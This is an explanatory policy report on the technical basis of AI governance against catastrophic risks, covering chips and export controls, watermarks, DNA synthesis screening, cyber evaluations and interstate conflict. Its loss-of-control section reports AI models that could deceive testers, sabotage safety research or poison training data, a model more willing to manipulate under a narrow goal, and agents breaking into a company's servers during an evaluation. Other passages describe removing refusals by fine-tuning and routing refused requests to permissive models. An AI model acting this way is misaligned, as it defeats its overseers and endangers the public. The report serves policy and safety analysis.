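# Technical knowledge for designing AI policies against catastrophic risks

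## What technical knowledge is for in AI policy

AI policy consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risks, meaning the chance that AI systems help kill very large numbers of people, disable services that whole populations depend on, or escape human control in a lasting way. Officials usually have in mind biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Biased hiring software and privacy breaches are also harmful and often come under the same laws, but they are not catastrophes in this sense.

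A governance measure is any step a government, a group of states or a company takes to lower such a risk by steering how people develop or use AI. Examples include a licence requirement for exporting chips, a duty to report large projects, a limit on publishing certain models, and an inspection agreement between two states. Each depends on claims about engineering. An export licence requirement slows a rival only if the rival cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere, and a reporting duty works only if somebody can tell when a company has failed to report. Such claims can stop being true within three years.

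### From the chip to the user

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic that AI runs on. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, has 80 billion transistors, and developers link thousands of such chips together. "Compute" means both the chips and the processing work they do. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a whole project's size in total FLOP.

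Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to train a model using 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

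The chips spend those 29 days training the model. To train a language model, the software predicts the next word in a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the next guess is closer. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are the model. They are stored in a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars in compute to produce, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it again, much more briefly, on selected examples. Fine-tuning makes the model useful as an assistant and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

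Running a trained model is called inference. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains the process. The model produces text one word at a time, choosing each word from a list of candidates that fit the preceding text. When several fit about equally well, a random number determines the choice. Each word requires a new round of computation, so a service with millions of users needs many chips long after training has ended.

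Users see only an application. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) points out to legislators that ChatGPT is an application; the model beneath it at the time was GPT-4o. The distinction matters legally because a duty on the application binds the company that runs the service, but not someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on other machines. Models whose weights anyone may download are called open-weight models. Ben Brooks said on a Lawfare podcast that what matters to a regulator is that the weights are public, though people still argue over what "open source" means in AI.

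### Technical AI governance

The work of checking such facts and building what a policy needs to function is called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where governance means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

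Some technical work identifies where intervention is needed. For example, people who track progress in video generation can warn of convincing fakes before they spread. Other work helps officials judge whether a measure would be effective, since the choice between registration and disclosure, or between advance approval and later liability, can depend on technical details. The rest develops ways to enforce rules and comply with them. A reliable way to test a model without access to its weights, for instance, would let independent auditors check far more systems.

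Reuel and colleagues map the field as a grid. One axis lists what a measure can act on: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists abilities a governing body might want, including assessment, access, verification and security. For example, confirming a chip's location falls under verification of compute, and preventing the theft of weights falls under security of models. The grid excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the tools are speculative and that some could be misused. Chips that report on their use could expose a secret project, but they could also be used to spy on ordinary customers. Even a full set of tools would not settle questions such as which countries get a say, and some critics hold that politics blocks good policy far more than missing knowledge does.

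Laws already depend on tools that nobody has built. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the research. Rules in the EU and the US required developers to notify the government about large training runs, but outsiders had no way to verify that such a run was under way. Rules also required developers to evaluate their models for dangers, but for many risks no evaluation existed. President Trump revoked the main American text in the comparison, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025, but the gap between rules and tools remains. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

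AI policy lacks qualified people as well as tools. Reuel and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in the US went into government, while more than 65 per cent went into industry. The figures date from 2017, before governments founded institutes to test AI models, so they are a better guide to the starting point than to the present. *Technical governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still describes far more posts than qualified people to fill them. The harm such a shortage can do is easier to see in aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand what a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 could do, and they classed it as low-risk. The software escaped closer scrutiny, and investigators later implicated it in the crashes that grounded the aircraft. Industry pressure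 and thin resources also contributed. Regulators could easily make the same mistake under AI laws that sort systems into risk classes.

Hiring engineers does not solve the problem if they only answer the questions they are asked. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of counting training compute. Engineers can propose several ways to count it, and each covers a different set of models. Policymakers realize only after seeing the options that they wanted to cover just a handful of models, and the engineers then have to set the cutoff again.

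### Two cases

People who work on AI policy tell a story about an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train it originally. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restrictions on the open release of some models. The story is second-hand and the policymaker is unnamed, so it is poor evidence of what officials in general know, but its reasoning is still worth following.

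Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, and further fine-tuning can undo those refusals. David Rozado reported spending under 300 dollars on compute to change ChatGPT's political leanings through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Removing safeguards is a different alteration, but the figure indicates the likely scale of the cost. The refusals of an open-weight model therefore offer little protection against anyone with modest skill and a motive, and the developer cannot reverse publication once people hold copies. If altering a model cost as much as training it, only a few rich companies could do so, and a developer could publish the weights with some confidence that the refusals would last.

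A policymaker who knows that a model's refusals can be undone will ask what the model can do without its safeguards, and will want the answer before the weights are published. This knowledge does not prove that governments should restrict open release. Undoing refusals exposes only abilities the model already has, so it adds little risk if none of them are dangerous. Restrictions would also hamper outside researchers who need the weights to study how models work.

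In the other case, the policy came before the facts. A watermark is a pattern in AI output that people do not notice but the right software can detect. By 2023 the EU, the White House and the G7 had all taken up the idea. Bucknall uses it as his example of policy aspirations diverging from technical reality, because nobody was certain that a watermark could survive determined attempts to remove it, and its purpose was unclear, especially for text, which anyone can reword.

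Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In Anthropic's method for marking text, when several next words would serve equally well, the choice is determined by a secret key and the few preceding words instead of the ordinary random number. Readers see nothing odd, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage fit it.

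Detecting the watermark requires many free word choices, so short passages, statements of fact, computer code and lightly corrected human prose carry little or no signal. A complete rewrite removes the watermark. The key identifies only Claude's output, so the absence of a watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters of the EU's accompanying code set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because watermarking harms the quality of very short texts.

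By then the drafters had taken much of this into account. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* calls for marking that is robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible" and provides for a review at least every two years. It also generally calls for several layers of marking because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, no single technique currently meets the legal duty. The code is voluntary, and by GeekWire's count only 82 of its roughly 190 signatories signed the part on marking, though those 82 include the largest developers.

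The rule had some success. Anthropic says it introduced the watermark to comply, so the law brought an existing technique (Google DeepMind had published the method in 2024) into wide use. But the law could not make the technique robust. Such watermarks suit cooperative companies that label their output honestly, but are weak against someone trying to deceive. An official who understands this will treat a watermark as evidence that AI was involved, draw no conclusion from a missing one, and look for other defences against impersonation and fraud.

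### The argument behind any technical measure

Both cases have the same structure underneath. To claim that a measure will lower a catastrophic risk by controlling some technical thing, whether chips, weights or a service, is to rely on four premises:

1. The risk passes through the thing that the measure regulates.
2. The regulator can see that thing and control it.
3. For the people who matter, evasion costs more than it gains.
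4. The measure is ready before the danger arrives, and it lasts long enough.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it can be weak even when each premise is likely. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. But a premise can be partly true. A measure that covers most routes to a disaster, or stops only amateurs, may still be worth adopting, provided nobody mistakes it for complete protection.

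A policy designer can test the first premise by tracing each route to the harm and looking for any that bypass what the policy regulates. Controls on large stocks of chips do little about a danger that a small model could pose. Watermark rules have the same weakness, because a forger can use a model that doesn't watermark its output.

The second premise explains why so many proposals settle on compute. Ansari summarises the usual case: compute is detectable, because training needs buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of power; excludable, because governments can deny people access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, because one can count operations. Data, algorithms and finished weights, by contrast, are easy to copy and leave little trace. But detecting a building doesn't reveal what its equipment is being used for. Power readings alone cannot be used to distinguish AI training from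 a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

Evading a measure is worthwhile when G > C + pF, where G is what the actor gains by evading it, C is the cost of the workaround, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Fine-tuning is cheap, so C is tiny for anyone who wants to remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. Sometimes the penalty is zero because the workaround is legal. When the US first restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it set a performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed to fall below that threshold. The terms also differ between actors. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover matters to a company with European customers but not to a foreign intelligence service,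 so a policymaker has to decide whom a measure should stop before asking whether it will work.

The fourth premise gets the least attention in policy documents, and it may be the hardest to meet. Proposals for AI treaties often rely on chips that count their own operations and report them in a form nobody can falsify, but no working version exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop them, and a further 4 years before enough are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The scheme also depends on conditions that may weaken over a similar period, above all the concentration of advanced chipmaking in a few firms. A government that might want such chips in the 2030s would have to pay for the engineering now, before it has decided whether to use them.

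## How the main catastrophic risks depend on technology

A biological attack, a large cyberattack, an AI system that escapes control, and a conflict between states over AI each need a different mix of compute, access to a capable model, expertise, materials and time. A policy measure reduces a risk most when it targets the input that is hardest to replace.

### Biological attack

To cause a mass outbreak, an attacker would have to plan the attack, obtain a pathogen or its genetic material, do the laboratory work that makes it live and infectious, produce enough of it, and release it. A language model can help with the planning and with computer-based design work. Compute is rarely the obstacle, since querying an existing model takes little of it. Models trained on biological data can also be small, which is why the revoked Executive Order 14110 gave them a lower compute threshold.

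AI already helps a lot with digital tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) on three tasks: programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

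*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The study randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

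Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent) and usually got further through the steps of each task before failing. Because so few people finished all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success a little, made no difference or more than doubled it.

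The trial had too little statistical power to rule out a worrying effect on the whole process. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial left out steps that would stop many real attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the trial and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

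The trial used models from mid-2025, and some of the obstacles its novices faced have probably shrunk since. The models often gave people wrong DNA sequences and reagents, a kind of error that newer systems make less often. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a finding that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Better text may do little, however, for someone who lacks hand skills such as keeping cells alive, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A robot can supply some of the missing skill. Liu and colleagues ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA correctly, and the novices in the trial also had access to o4-mini. The trial is therefore good evidence about untrained people using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't put an upper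 limit on what is possible with trained people, later models, or models connected to laboratory equipment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with biological software may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each alone.

Developers have to decide on safeguards faster than anyone can run such a trial. Anthropic turned on protections against biological and chemical weapons with Claude Opus 4, which its Frontier Red Team describes as a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results. Anthropic made a stronger claim in its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical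 or biological weapons. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and they concern capable groups, whereas the trial concerned beginners.

The cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved people with training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that, in five cases, the company banned working scientists whose research could have supported weapons development, though it said it could not assert that they meant harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Much of this work is dual-use. For example, a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

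People can get around limits on who may use one company's model. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes an intermediary platform that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude refused them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities. A bird flu researcher who was shut out of the most capable models continued with weaker ones. Developers also cannot monitor or ban people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

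### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with instructions from an AI model would still need to obtain genetic material. Laboratories usually buy it from synthesis companies, which make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and physical capability. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. This screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it would still have some value if every restriction on models failed.

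In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen nucleic acid synthesis. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. The manufacturers' support counts for more because DNA suppliers pay most of the cost of screening and AI developers pay hardly any. US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter's warning about eroding "knowledge barriers" when he pressed the White House on the issue that month.

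NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with an exception for limited offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

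The policy came 15 months after the deadline set by the executive order behind it, and it takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, though two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) collects reactions from American specialists, who mostly welcomed the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it leaves out machines already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money for its new tasks.

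Screening rules in one country also leave a gap, because a customer turned away there can try a provider in another. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's figures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American buyers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 per cent of providers to screen by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if those targets are met, nearly one provider in five might not screen, and an attacker needs only one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa therefore also want policies and disclosures that keep outsiders from learning which providers are lax.

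A policymaker who accepts this account of the risk would extend screening to every buyer, pay for NIST to test the screeners against sequences designed with AI, and raise the subject with the Chinese government. Screening would still miss some attacks. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness, which help against natural outbreaks too.

### Large-scale cyberattack

An attacker on a computer network has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, get in, move through the network to the machines that matter, and steal data or shut systems down. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker must do this to very many organisations at once or to a service that a whole population needs. A shortage of skilled labour used to limit these attacks, but software can now do much of the work. Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack has no step that requires a laboratory or physical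 delivery.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much of a cyberattack a model can complete alone. It built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

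AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 runs and a second, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 runs. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models exceeded that trend.

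These networks were easier targets than a well-run bank or power company. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that such a model can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but says it cannot tell how the model would do against strong defences. The models kept getting further as AISI let them process more text, up to the limit of the test, so their success depends partly on compute.

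Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics noted GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic may have exaggerated how exceptional its model was. But when two companies' models have the same skill, restricting one of them does less to contain it, and if open-weight models had strong cyber skills, no company could control their use.

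Criminals have not needed the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the attackers in its cyber cases used Claude's ordinary models. One group broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customer organisations. Another intruder started with a single stolen credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. These are the company's own accounts of its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. They mostly describe theft and extortion, which are much less severe than disabling a country's hospitals.

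Time is the input that defenders can still influence. When a software maker publishes a security update, or patch, attackers can study it to find the weakness it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If an organisation takes 30 days to install the patch and attackers take 20 days to build a working attack, the organisation is exposed for the remaining 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, even though the organisation installs the patch as quickly as before. Anthropic reports that criminals are already racing to exploit published patches in this way.

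AI also speeds up what attackers do after a break-in. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rebuild the software until they no longer did. A defence that relies on recognising known attacks is much less useful against such a group. AISI recommends installing updates promptly, controlling who has access to what, configuring systems securely and keeping full logs.

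Governments can act on P directly. They can pay for updates in hospitals and utilities that run old equipment, set deadlines for patching essential services, and help software makers find weaknesses before attackers do. The need to find weaknesses first is a reason to let defenders use a strong model before everyone else can. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. A head start helps only if organisations install the fixes.

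### Loss of control

Misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm, whereas in a loss-of-control scenario the AI system itself acts against the intentions of the people running it, who fail to notice or cannot stop it. The system would need a tendency to act this way, the skill to do so undetected, and access to something worth tampering with, such as the developer's code, computers or the training of its next model. The harm becomes catastrophic if the system gains lasting control over resources or corrupts later models that people then trust.

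Evaluators therefore test whether a model can do long stretches of AI research unsupervised, because it could then influence its own successors. They also test its hacking skill, which it would need to break out of the machines that confine it, and its ability to deceive people or do damage that reviewers overlook. According to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could manipulate safety research, hide weaknesses in code or poison the training data of future models.

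Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. In some tests where testers told it to pursue one narrow objective, the model was more willing than its predecessors to manipulate or deceive others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage by the company's own models as a separate threat, and bases its assessment partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of current ones. Those tests found some misbehaviour in particular situations but no dangerous, coherent goals. This kind of evidence gets weaker as models improve, because a model good enough at deception to be dangerous might also behave well whenever it detects a test.

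The danger can arise before any outsider has used the model. After training a model, a developer tests it and often uses it to write code and run experiments, sometimes for months before release. During that time the model may have more access to the developer's systems than any customer will give it to theirs. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. A law that requires safety tests before release would apply too late in such a case, and would never apply to a model the developer didn't release.

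Release dates are also a poor guide to when a model's abilities change. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI notes that capabilities can jump without a new release. A regulator who wants to catch these jumps would attach duties to events before release, such as the start of a large training run, the first internal use of a model, or the moment a developer lets it change important code without review.

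Compute is scarce here, unlike in biological misuse. The systems that most worry evaluators come from very large training projects that few companies can afford, so a government can at least identify whom to regulate. Inside those companies, the scarce input is access, which the developer controls. The developer can limit what an agent may touch, record what it does and require a person to approve certain steps. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and research what AI security most needs. In the resulting paper, *AI Security Priorities*, permission systems for agents ranked third in importance, and the study of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for firms that sell related services.

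Release matters much more for biological and cyber misuse than for loss of control. Before release, an outsider who wants to misuse a model has to steal the weights or get help from an insider. After a hosted release, the developer can still ban accounts, add filters or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall published weights. Release rules are therefore important for preventing misuse, and open release deserves the strictest test. Rules against loss of control need to apply earlier, while the model is still inside the developer.

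### Conflict between states

States could come into conflict over AI even if no model ever helped a terrorist or disobeyed its developer. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military or economic advantage from AI might steal the rival's model weights, sabotage its data centres, or rush its own systems into use with less testing. The rival might respond in the same way, and the conflict could spread beyond AI. A mistaken belief is enough to start this, so reliable information about what the other side is doing is one of the scarce inputs, along with compute and time.

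The evidence on this risk is thinner than on the other three and is mostly expert judgement. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted gave top priority to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and AI makes that harder. Anthropic's investigators write that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who carried it out, because one person can now run campaigns that once needed a well-funded team. A government could therefore mistake a criminal's attack on a data centre for an act of war.

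States also use AI in existing conflicts. In Anthropic's account, the Russian group stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent days working out how the drone was built. CBS News reports that an account linked to Iran used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against American naval forces. Neither operation required the state to do a giant training run of its own, so denying a rival chips would not have stopped them.

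Chip controls can slow a rival's largest projects and preserve a lead. They can also make stealing model weights more attractive, since the thief avoids the cost of training, and they may persuade the rival that it has to act before it falls further behind. A government that adopts chip controls for security therefore also has to protect its own developers' weights, and has reason to keep a channel open for explaining incidents. Agreements to limit AI development would address the fear of falling behind more directly, if each side could verify the other's compliance. ChinaTalk proposes DNA screening as an easier subject for American and Chinese negotiators, because it is narrow, relatively easy to verify and would require neither country to give up much AI development.

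### Matching measures to risks

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments both to place duties on developers and to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Anthropic is a developer advising on its own regulation, but combining measures makes sense regardless, because each measure below acts on an input that at least one of the four risks does not need.

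| Measure | Biological attack | Large-scale cyberattack | Loss of control | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on large stocks of chips | Weak: existing models already help | Partial: slows stronger models and the largest campaigns | Useful: covers the biggest training projects | Mixed: preserves a lead but may provoke theft or sabotage |
| Filters and account bans on hosted models | Partial: users can move to other models | Partial, for the same reason | Weak: the danger can arise before release | Weak: states can run their own models |
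| Securing weights and confining models | Protects closed models only | Protects closed models only | Strong: limits what a system can reach | Useful: makes theft harder |
| Tests and oversight before internal use | Gives early warning | Gives early warning | Strong, unless the model can deceive its testers | Weak, unless rivals can trust the results |
| DNA synthesis screening | Strong where suppliers take part, whatever the model | None | Only if a system tried to order DNA | Little direct effect; a possible subject for cooperation |
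| Fast patching and network defence | None | Strong: shortens exposure | Partial: makes it harder to spread to other networks | Partial: makes sabotage harder |
| Verified limits agreed between states | Weak: small projects escape notice | Weak: existing models remain in use | Useful if inspectors can see internal work | Strong if each side can check the other |

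## The chip supply chain and export controls

Chip controls are most effective against dangers that depend on very large training projects, and governments have taken them further than most other AI measures. Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The controls can work only while few firms are able to make such chips and officials can find out where the chips go and who uses them.

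### Why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons to regulate compute. Governments can detect it, withhold it and measure it, and very few firms supply it. The paper scores each ingredient of AI, and the finished model, on all four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
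|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Data and algorithms score badly because they are easy to copy, and a ban on sharing them mainly restrains law-abiding people at home. Governments can influence where skilled people work through visas and education, but civil liberties limit how far they may go. Nobody has a good measure of talent either, since citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers. Frontier models score high for concentration because only a few developers make them.

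These scores are judgements rather than measurements. Sastry and colleagues concede that they considered only deep learning, the compute-intensive kind of AI behind today's large models, and that this biases their analysis towards compute. They also accept that chip controls will miss small specialised models, and they would exempt small-scale computing. A government that took their advice would use chip rules only to monitor and steer a few dozen large projects.

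### From a design to a working chip

Nvidia designs AI chips, which are manufactured by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds the chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon, projecting patterns of light onto it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations, but the labels no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

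An AI chip also needs fast memory. To produce each word, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and it is idle while it waits for them. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait by stacking memory chips and joining them to the processor with a very wide connection. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or with a comparable share of working chips.

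According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which most AI developers use. Nvidia's position is the easiest of these for competitors to weaken, because AMD and Google also design AI chips. But a new designer usually has to hire TSMC and buy memory from the same three suppliers, so a control on manufacturing can apply to a chip regardless of who designed it.

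Such a control works only if the factory knows who it is making chips for. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules bar from using TSMC. TSMC had made the processor for another customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, makes factories and packaging firms presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption, which rely on an approved designer, an approved packaging firm, or a designer that meets set criteria.

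BIS narrowed these exceptions in November 2026, which will hurt some legitimate firms. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain listed countries cannot qualify under the set criteria. Israel is not on the list, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The United States makes neither ASML's machines nor most of the world's advanced chips, so it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology and relies on allied governments for the rest. The Dutch government, for example, has not let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its authority over foreign-made products with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The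 changes that month added controls on some high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024). Without these controls, a company that could not buy finished AI chips could have imported the memory and built its own chips.

The changes also revised the definition of advanced production, which matters because a factory that makes only ordinary chips may buy many tools freely. Processors count as advanced if they are made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or if their transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. Flash memory counts if it has at least 128 layers, and working memory if each cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres. These thresholds are well behind the frontier, so officials get some warning before a factory is ready to make AI chips.

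### How long the concentration may last

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, and expect it to remain so in the coming years, because it would have to be so large and complex. They assessed only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles. Their conclusion is about hidden factories, so it doesn't apply to the chip industry China is building openly.

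China can weaken the controls by making enough adequate chips, even if it doesn't match TSMC. Older lithography machines can draw fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, although every extra exposure takes time and spoils more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC used this approach to make a 7-nanometre phone processor that Huawei put on sale in 2023. Sastry and colleagues allowed for this possibility, writing that substitutes for extreme ultraviolet machines might work but would be significantly less efficient.

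Estimates of how many AI chips China makes this way are poor. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. That would be about 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Kessler's figure is weak evidence about output in 2026, because he was forecasting only 2025 and was defending controls that his own agency runs.

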